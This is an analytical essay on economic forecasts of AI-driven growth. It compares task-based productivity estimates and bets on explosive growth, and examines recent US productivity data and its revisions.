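The weak productivity figures of the 2010s brought official forecasts down as they accumulated, but they explain the neglect of takeoff models less well because the timing is wrong. Hanson wrote his model between 1998 and 2001, when American productivity was growing fast, and the leading growth economists mostly left the subject alone. Nordhaus took it up in 2015 and Aghion, Jones and Jones in 2017, when productivity growth was very weak.

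Another explanation is that economists had almost no AI to study until machine learning began to improve quickly in the 2010s. In 2001, most growth economists chose to analyse real technologies rather than an imaginary one. Even in 2021, Jones wrote that machine learning was not "anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions". Korinek saw no clear sign in the data that machines were gradually becoming better substitutes for workers. Nordhaus had looked for such signs and found few. Economists gave this reason themselves, which is good evidence that it influenced them. However, a lack of data about a technology that doesn't exist yet can't show that it never will.

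Much of the takeoff literature also appeared outside the leading journals. Hanson's model was a working paper, and Davidson and Roodman wrote for a foundation. Aghion, Jones and Jones published their work as a chapter in a conference volume. The chapter's quality doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The economist Seth Benzell assessed it for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and gave it 4 out of 5 for the level of journal it merited.

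But the stagnationists also made their arguments outside the leading journals. Cowen wrote a short popular book, Summers revived secular stagnation in a speech, and Gordon's most famous paper on the subject first circulated as a working paper. Summers might have received attention because he was a former Treasury secretary, but Cowen and Hanson taught in the same economics department. Their subjects probably mattered more, since readers in 2011 could compare Cowen's argument with their own pay, while Hanson's was about machines that nobody had built.

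Economists may also have avoided takeoff models because speculative forecasts do little for an academic career, but this is conjecture. Good evidence would be records of journals rejecting such papers because of their subject, or of departments holding them against job candidates. The comments in the 2014 poll show only that many economists disliked long-range forecasting. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote that anyone who could predict innovation well should be an inventor instead of an economist, and Richard Thaler of Chicago was glad that nobody could prove such predictions wrong. Their objections apply just as much to Gordon, who forecast growth for up to 40 years, picked one of his numbers for its shock value, and became better known as a result.

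Some economists did study explosive growth. Nordhaus and Aghion were already among the most respected growth economists when they wrote about it, and both later won Nobel prizes. Charles Jones, whose equation underlies much of the argument on both sides, worked on it with Aghion and later commented on Davidson's report. They didn't treat the idea as absurd, but Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not near, and Aghion and his co-authors showed how bottlenecks could prevent it. Economists outside this small group could reasonably have concluded from these papers that capable people had looked into the matter and found nothing urgent.

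### Whether the neglect was reasonable

The stagnation view's standing was justified for forecasts of the next ten or twenty years. Productivity was growing slowly, and AI had no visible effect on it. Even Davidson accepted that the lack of early signs made explosive growth unlikely within about two decades. Adding a takeoff to the Congressional Budget Office's budget projections would not have made them more useful.

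Confidence about the rest of the century is harder to defend. Davidson cited a 2017 survey in which people working on AI gave an average chance of 30 or 60 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, that full automation would be possible by 2080. An economist who took the lower figure and thought full automation had only a one in ten chance of causing explosive growth would get an overall probability of 3 per cent. Davidson read the survey of growth experts as implying much less than 1 per cent.

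The people working on AI may have been far too optimistic, as Minsky was in 1967, and a result that changes so much with the wording of a question deserves little trust. But an economist would have needed to be very sure that they were wrong, or that bottlenecks would hold, to put the probability of a takeoff near zero. Economists had no special knowledge of how AI would develop, but they knew a good deal about bottlenecks and could have done more work on them. Studying the takeoff models didn't require a new kind of economics. Measuring which tasks in research and production would be hardest to automate would have been useful even to someone who expected no takeoff. In his review, Jones proposed almost exactly this. He suggested listing the goods and services that matter most to living standards and are hardest to automate, and then the parts of research that machines could take over.

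## How much AI could add to growth within a decade

Many economists who estimate AI's effect on growth over the next decade use the same short formula, but their answers differ by a factor of ten or more. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8 per cent. Both estimates are far below what some of the people who build AI expect, which is for the whole economy to grow by 10 per cent or more every year.

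### The task-based calculation

The formula relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If reviewing contracts accounts for 1 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.3 per cent. For AI as a whole:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where using it pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

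A task is exposed if AI could save a significant amount of time on it. The last term accounts for the fact that AI saves labour, which is only part of a task's cost.

Acemoglu estimated that 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and that using it would be profitable in 23 per cent of those, so AI would affect 4.6 per cent of the economy. He put the saving in labour costs at 27 per cent and labour's share of costs at 53.5 per cent, which would make the affected tasks 14.4 per cent cheaper. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent. Based on Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI would affect 30 per cent of the economy and make those tasks 23 per cent cheaper.

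A third set of numbers comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It presents three scenarios for the United States, called modest, substantial and extreme, without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios cover six years, from 2024 to the start of 2030, so their totals aren't directly comparable with the ten-year estimates. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side and converts the totals into annual rates.

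| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

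The scenarios express cost savings as logarithms, so 0.30 means that a task becomes 26 per cent cheaper, 0.45 means 36 per cent and 0.80 means 55 per cent. In both Aghion and Bunel's scenario and the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of the economy's tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI reaches that share in six years instead of ten and saves much more on each task.

In these scenarios, AI raises GDP by more than it raises TFP. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, while GDP is 8.3 per cent higher. GDP rises more because companies that replace workers with software also buy computers to run it, and the extra output from this investment is counted in growth accounting as a contribution from capital. GDP is 1.6 per cent higher in the modest scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. Almost all of the gain comes after 2027, so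 growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, even though TFP gains average about 2 points a year over the period.

### Whether the inputs are out of date

Acemoglu differs most from Aghion and Bunel on exposure, and the difference has little to do with newer AI. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated which tasks language models could speed up. Another study that rated tasks found 18.5 per cent exposure in rich countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found 60 per cent exposure in the United States and 68 per cent in Britain. That study didn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed work isn't concentrated in a few industries. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025)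 instead counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Korinek and colleagues start from how people use AI. By mid-2026, people were making significant work-related use of Claude in about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, with use that only assists a worker counted as half. This figure is rough because Claude is one of several AI assistants and the data come from the company that sells it. But Acemoglu's 20 per cent is meant to cover everything AI could usefully do by 2034, so it is very probably too low if use had already reached 14 per cent two years into that decade. Korinek and colleagues set the upper limit at 62 per cent, the share of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

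Acemoglu's weakest input is his estimate that AI would be profitable in 23 per cent of the tasks exposed to it. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and is based on prices at the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the cost of AI won't fall for ten years. Computing had been getting about 22 per cent cheaper a year, and at that rate the same study implies that AI would be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks after a decade. If costs halved every year, the figure would be about 80 per cent. The starting figure may also be too low for today's AI, because a language model is ready to use for many tasks, while a company often has to pay for a vision system to do just one.

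AI can be profitable to use long before most companies use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate from Census Bureau surveys that companies used AI for 10 per cent of the exposed work in mid-2026, which means AI was doing about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. That share would have to triple by the start of 2030 to match the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold for the substantial one and about 21-fold for the extreme one. It would only have to slightly more than triple by 2034 to reach Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent. His estimate of total use therefore looks low, and the extreme scenario would require companies to adopt AI extraordinarily fast.

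The evidence on cost savings is also old. Acemoglu averaged two studies of early language models. In one, AI cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent, and in the other it made customer service workers 14 per cent more productive. Aghion and Bunel instead used the customer service workers' gain after a few months, which was about 25 per cent. They also included a study that found a 56 per cent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. Their average is 40 per cent. All three studies tested people working with AI, so they can't show how much a company saves when AI does the whole job.

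Better models save more on each task, but they may not raise the average saving, because they also encourage companies to try AI on harder tasks, where it may save less. Acemoglu used this point to argue that even 0.66 per cent was too high. He wrote that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, but that much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. AI's performance in management or in diagnosing difficult cases would be better evidence on this than its recent achievements in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

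The choice of labour share hardly affects the result, because estimates of the share run only from 53.5 to 60 per cent. That choice does explain why two versions of Acemoglu's result are in circulation. The April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 per cent, which the formula produces with a labour share of 57 per cent. Acemoglu published the paper in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

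Updating the outdated inputs gives an estimate well above Acemoglu's. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied his framework to records of how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points of extra productivity growth a year. This could be too high, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Methods that don't use the framework give similar results. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of the American computer boom. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his colleagues extrapolated from investment in software, data and research. Their central estimate, in the abstract on MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

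On this evidence, a gain of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year is more plausible than Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07. A gain of that size would amount to a boom like the one from 1995 to 2004.

### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's version of the formula cannot predict a takeoff, whatever the inputs. Even if companies used AI for every task and saved the entire cost of labour, a labour share of 57 per cent would limit the rise in TFP to 57 per cent over the decade, or 4.6 per cent a year. This ceiling comes from the method, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for fairly small changes to an economy that otherwise stays the same. If machines could do everything, companies could also expand the workforce by building more of them, and growth would depend on how fast they did so.

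RAND, an American research organisation, simulated one economy in which AI only helps workers and another in which it can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second, with a median difference of 2.6 points. RAND calls this an upper bound on the benefits because it assumes that the advanced AI is safe and successfully deployed.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out automated research. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but sets aside the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel leave automated research out of their estimate too, and say that it might raise growth permanently.

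Research probably matters less within a decade than this criticism suggests. Korinek and colleagues included it in their model and found that it added less than 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The model gives research a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so when AI makes GDP about 30 per cent larger, research effort rises by the same proportion. Ideas then grow by a little over 2 per cent a year instead of 1.67 per cent, which makes little difference over a few years. The model also assumes that research still needs physical work and that discoveries don't improve AI itself, so Korinek and colleagues describe their result as a likely lower bound. In a separate 2026 model by Korinek, Davidson and others, automated research does cause explosive growth.

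Even some people who expect explosive growth doubt that research would be its main source. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises an argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. They argue this partly because research has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity.

The formula also includes only savings on things the economy already does, so it leaves out the value of a new medicine or a service that nobody could offer before. GDP misses part of this value too, because statisticians can compare a product's price only with its price in an earlier period, and a new product has none. Philip Trammell puts the problem more strongly in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, saying that "real GDP is not a quantity". Acemoglu also warns that some new AI tasks could have negative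 social value, according to a table of forecasts in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI growth extended*.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas believe that AI is improving explosively, but they don't expect explosive economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they call growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That is more than twice the current rate and far more than Acemoglu expects.

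Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. They argue that such a model makes five assumptions about the real world, and that double-digit growth requires all of them to hold:

1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** A capable system adds nothing to GDP until companies reorganise their work around it. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags".
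2. **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Otherwise the Baumol effect takes hold, and growth depends on things that still need human work or scarce materials. One example is what Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the relational sector: goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved.
3. **Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.** Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend.
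4. **AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.**
5. **AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.**

The first two assumptions are the strongest part of the argument. In mid-2026 AI was doing 1 to 2 per cent of the economy's work by Korinek and colleagues' measure. Much of what people buy, such as housing and child care, is hard to automate with software.

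The third also has some force. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent within a few years, and unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The model leaves out any fall in spending that this might cause. An AI boom could therefore bring back the shortage of demand that worried Summers, although investment in data centres and robots would add to demand.

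But Moll and Imas are wrong that double-digit growth needs all five conditions. The extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent growth with hardly any contribution from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu had already shown that cheap machine workers could be enough without any improvement in technology. The fourth condition is also a matter of degree, since an economy growing by 15 per cent a year could lose several per cent of its output to cyberattacks and still grow by more than 10 per cent. Requiring more conditions makes an outcome look less likely. If five independent conditions each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time.

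Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make the economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This exercise is useful for anyone who thinks annual growth of 10 or 15 per cent sounds modest, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

### The bet

Moll has bet money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. If official statistics include AI systems in the population, the parties will still divide GDP by the number of humans.

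The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Imas and Moll wrote that "we have put money on this", but Imas isn't one of the parties.

At odds of four to one, the bet makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent, so MacAskill and the others need not think it likely. A win for Moll would not prove the article right either. He would win even if the economy grew by 12 per cent every year from 2030 to 2033, although his forecast would then have been badly wrong.

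### Forecasts of 10 per cent or more

Moll and Imas quote several people they disagree with. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, but his words would also fit two doublings in a decade, or about 15 per cent a year.

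| Forecast | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points a year | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 points a year | TFP |
| Haskel | up to +1 point a year | US labour productivity |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | GDP |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | GDP |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | GDP |

The first three figures are additions to normal growth, and the last three are total growth rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applied a similar range of forecasts to American GDP and found that they differed by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

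The developers argue that AI will work like an enormous number of new employees. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that if AI took over many jobs within a few years, that alone could cause a burst of growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulated economy can grow by more than 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

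These results are closer to Korinek and colleagues' than the argument between economists and developers might suggest. Their extreme scenario also has AI doing 30 per cent of the economy's work, and gives growth of 15 per cent. In both models, the tasks left to humans limit growth to a roughly similar degree. If AI did take over 30 per cent of all work by 2030, double-digit growth would be a fairly ordinary prediction. It is uncertain whether AI could reach that share so soon, since it was doing only about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026.

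Technology companies are investing as if large gains were coming. The five largest American ones spent $380 billion on capital equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimated how much growth would justify this spending. They found a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030, depending on the scenario, and long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, but they could be wrong, and a company may also invest for fear of falling behind a rival.

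### Disagreements about AI and disagreements about the economy

Some of these disputes are about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu doubts that it will master work with no clear measure of success, while the developers think it will. His dispute with Aghion and Bunel is only partly about AI's abilities. Almost half of the tenfold gap between their results comes from different estimates of exposure, though they partly mean different things by the word. Another third comes from different estimates of whether using AI is profitable, which depends on prices and how companies work as well as on the technology.

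Moll and Imas's dispute with the developers is almost entirely about how the economy will respond to AI. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and say the explosion in capabilities has already begun. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, also distinguished capabilities from economic effects in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), saying that an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

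Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and analyzed statistically why their forecasts differ. The results suggest that forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better benchmark results alone would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

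Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, is the best-known defender of the view that the economy will respond slowly to AI. He and Christopher Tonetti argue that production is a chain whose weakest links limit output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his version of Benjamin Jones's point about computers: the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2 per cent.

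The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls Jones and Tonetti's paper a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but says it is unlikely to change any optimist's mind because nothing in the model is specific to AI. The computers of the past 50 years made calculation almost free and left people to do everything else. If AI does the same for a larger set of tasks, the comparison with past automation holds, and growth will depend on the tasks people still have to do. The comparison would not hold if AI could also take over those tasks, including the physical ones. Korinek and colleagues left physical tasks out of their model, which is largely why they stopped it at 2030.

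## What US productivity figures since 2020 show

Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson turned their long argument into a $400 bet on the 2020s, registered on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the American private nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he called the bet "more of a reputational bet".

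Gordon's main reason was that productivity had grown by only 1.1 per cent a year in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a 2026 blog post by a co-author and business partner of Brynjolfsson's. Growth would have to speed up by more than 60 per cent for Gordon to lose. Brynjolfsson argued that AI affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery, though he expected a delay, and perhaps a dip, while companies reorganised. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) notes that Gordon did expect the pandemic to help a little by pushing companies to digitise and reorganise their work.

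Brynjolfsson set himself a fairly low target. In the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity growth since 1947 averages 2.1 per cent a year, and he needs slightly less than that. The Bureau also puts growth between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019 at 1.5 per cent a year, well above Gordon's figure for the 2010s. To meet the target, growth has to be only a fifth higher than the Bureau's 1.5 per cent.

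### How much growth Brynjolfsson still needs

Growth of 1.8 per cent a year, compounded over the nine and three-quarter years of the bet, raises output per hour by 19 per cent. Most of that has already happened. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the Bureau's November release, in which productivity had grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the fourth quarter of 2019. That is one quarter before the bet starts, but if productivity barely changed in that quarter, the calculation is:

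1. Growth of 2.2 per cent a year for six and three-quarter years has raised output per hour by about 15.8 per cent.
2. To be 19 per cent up by the end of 2029, it has to rise by another 2.7 per cent or so.
3. There are 13 quarters left, so it has to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year.

Counting from the end of 2019 instead raises the required rate to 1.0 per cent, and rounding in the Bureau's figure could move that rate by about 0.1 percentage points either way. The table uses this slightly stricter starting point to show how the bet would end at different growth rates.

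| Growth a year until the end of 2029 | When productivity last grew at about this rate | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Five years to mid-2015 | 1.6% | Gordon |
| 1.1% | The 2010s, by Gordon's figure | 1.84% | Brynjolfsson, narrowly |
| 1.5% | 2007–2019 | 2.0% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2% | Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.8% | 1995–2004 | 2.4% | Brynjolfsson |

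Brynjolfsson would therefore win even if growth fell back immediately to the rate Gordon cited for the 2010s. To win, Gordon would need something worse, such as another slump like the one in the early 2010s or a deep fall in productivity like the one in 2022.

### How far revisions move the figures

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025. He wrote that the data suggested the economy was moving from an investment phase "into a harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve, but he did not claim to have won the bet.

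The first official figures for the whole year came out a few weeks later, in the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity was on average 2.2 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024. In the last quarter it was 2.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, a figure much closer to Brynjolfsson's, but by August the Bureau had cut this to 2.5 per cent.

The annual figures have also been revised. Marketplace put productivity growth for 2024 at 2.7 per cent, but a year later the figure was 3.0 per cent. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports further increases for both years in November.

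| Date of estimate | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| March 2026 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| November 2026 | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Figures for single quarters are much less reliable. The Bureau initially estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8 per cent. It cut the estimate to 0.3 per cent in June (Quartz, 2026) and raised it back to 0.8 per cent in August. It also raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

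These changes happen because productivity is output divided by hours worked, and statisticians keep revising both. In March the Bureau matched its monthly payroll survey to more complete employment records and found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. It didn't change its output estimate, so its productivity estimate rose. That correction was the main reason the estimate of average growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

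Output estimates can be revised as well. After the Bureau's November release, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, according to *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* (2026). A good part of the increase came from a lower estimate of inflation in the GDP figures, which the department cut from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent. The Bureau will probably raise its estimate of 3.6 per cent for productivity growth in that quarter.

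Revisions could still affect the bet. If they lowered average growth since 2019 back to 2.0 per cent, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.2 per cent a year until the end of 2029, instead of 0.8. Most of the important revisions so far have favoured him.

### The pandemic and the timing of the rise

The pandemic made productivity jump and then fall, largely by changing who was working rather than through technology. Suppose 80 workers each produce $60 an hour and 20 restaurant workers each produce $20, for an average of $52. If all the restaurant workers lose their jobs, the average rises 15 per cent to $60, although nobody has become more productive. It falls again when they return. Something like this happened between 2020 and 2022, with productivity falling by 1.5 per cent in 2022.

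Syverson (2026) therefore looks at growth after mid-2022, when he thinks this distortion had passed. Since then, productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. If the difference lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up 7 per cent higher. The average since the end of 2019 is almost the same, so starting from a low point doesn't exaggerate the recovery much.

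The timing weakens the case that generative AI caused the faster growth, which began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Companies took longer still to use such tools widely. According to the Bureau's August figures, output per hour was nearly 4 per cent higher in mid-2026 than it would have been at the earlier 1.5 per cent rate, and roughly a quarter of that gain had appeared by mid-2022.

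In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, one of the economists behind the J-curve, attributes the recent gains to the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is too new to affect national figures. His explanation fits the timing better, but it is hard to test because companies have mixed those older systems with ordinary software for years.

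### Rival explanations

Syverson points to a burst of job changes and new businesses during the pandemic. People who change jobs often move to companies that can make better use of them, and new companies can replace less efficient ones. This would reverse part of the decline in competition that Fort et al. and Asterisk described, but Syverson notes only that the burst began at about the right time and does not estimate its effect.

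Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", argues that remote work has raised productivity. Companies whose staff work from home need less office space and can hire people who live far away. Time saved on commuting doesn't by itself raise measured productivity, because statisticians never counted commuting as work. Remote work spread suddenly in 2020, which helps to explain gains that came before generative AI. But a single change in where people work raises the level of productivity once, so it becomes a weaker explanation the longer fast growth continues.

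Spending on data centres can raise productivity even if AI has not yet helped anyone do their job. The $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025 was a little over 1 per cent of GDP. If that equipment earns 15 per cent a year, a typical return before depreciation, it adds about 0.2 per cent to output. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money went abroad and some replaced old equipment. The spending could still account for more than a quarter of the extra growth in 2025, but for very little in 2022 and 2023, when the companies were investing far less.

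More equipment per worker can't be the whole explanation, since Syverson finds the same pattern in TFP, which accounts for growth in capital. But ordinary TFP also rises when companies work their staff and machines harder. For example, a warehouse with plenty of orders ships more parcels an hour than a quiet one with the same people and forklifts.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly TFP series, based on John Fernald's research, that tries to remove the effect of changes in how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. It infers these changes from the length of the working week, because companies that need more output tend to lengthen hours and increase effort at the same time. This makes the series a better guide than the Bureau's quarterly figures to whether a rise will last. It can't show whether AI is responsible, because the adjusted growth would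 still include the effects of remote work, new businesses and better management.

Harder work is also unlikely to explain four years of faster growth. To add 0.7 percentage points to growth every year, companies would have to be using the same staff and machines almost 3 per cent more intensively than in mid-2022. They might manage that, but not indefinitely, and the gain would disappear in the next recession.

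### Looking for AI in industries and companies

If AI were behind the rise, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Syverson tested this by measuring how each industry's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, then comparing that change with the share of the industry's companies using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants used it least.

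Productivity tended to improve more in industries that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be a coincidence. The main exception was retail, where productivity rose a lot although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern puts the result on "thin statistical ice".

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The industries that use the most AI also have many office jobs that people can do from home, so Bloom's explanation predicts much the same pattern. The later period also starts in 2019, well before most companies had access to generative AI. A better test would compare companies in the same industry, with similar amounts of remote work, before and after they adopted AI.

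Most of the about 6,000 executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had made no difference to their company's productivity. The study, which Syverson cites, is a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues.

The formula Acemoglu used suggests that this is to be expected. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI was doing about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work in mid-2026. If it saves 27 to 40 per cent of the labour cost of that work, and labour is 57 per cent of all costs, it has raised TFP by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in total. Since mid-2022, productivity has risen by almost 3 per cent more than it would have at its old rate. By this calculation, the use of AI explains about a tenth of that extra growth. The share would be larger if the calculation included investment in data centres, or if companies save more than the early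 experiments found.

An executive could easily miss a gain of 0.3 per cent, particularly if employees use AI without telling anyone, so the survey is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. It is better evidence that AI isn't the main cause of the national improvement, because executives would be much more likely to notice a gain ten times as large.

Syverson concludes that AI may be contributing to the acceleration now but probably did not start it by itself. He adds that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts, which is reasonable because the effects of the pandemic and remote work should fade while companies' use of AI grows. He also thinks it is too early to know where the economy is on the J-curve, while Brynjolfsson, who developed the idea with him, believes the harvest phase has begun.

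### What the figures can decide

US output per hour rose by almost 16 per cent between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. Growth of 1 to 1.5 per cent a year would have raised it by 7 to 11 per cent, so the figures are already strong evidence against a forecast that productivity would keep growing at that rate. Revisions of the usual size would not close the gap, though several bad years could still bring the average for the decade down.

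Gordon's 2014 forecast of 1.3 per cent annual productivity growth covered the 25 to 40 years after 2007, so a few good years don't refute it on their own. But the Bureau's current figures imply average growth of about 1.7 per cent since the end of 2007. Productivity would have to almost stop growing until the end of 2032 to bring the 25-year average down to 1.3 per cent. Over 40 years, growth of about 0.9 per cent a year from now on would be enough. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gordon because he was forecasting productivity for the whole economy, where it usually grows more slowly than in the nonfarm business sector. Even so, the 25-year version of his forecast will probably prove too low.

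None of this is evidence of a takeoff. The recent improvement has not yet matched an ordinary boom like that of 1995–2004. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) shows that productivity grew no faster in the year to the third quarter of 2026 than it has on average since 1947.

Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0 per cent in that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall could be a sign of automation, but it may only continue an older trend. Nordhaus had found capital's share rising since 2000, long before companies could use AI to do much of their work.

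Ordinary productivity growth today doesn't rule out a later takeoff. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, almost all the gain comes after 2027, so productivity in 2026 would be much the same as in their modest scenario.

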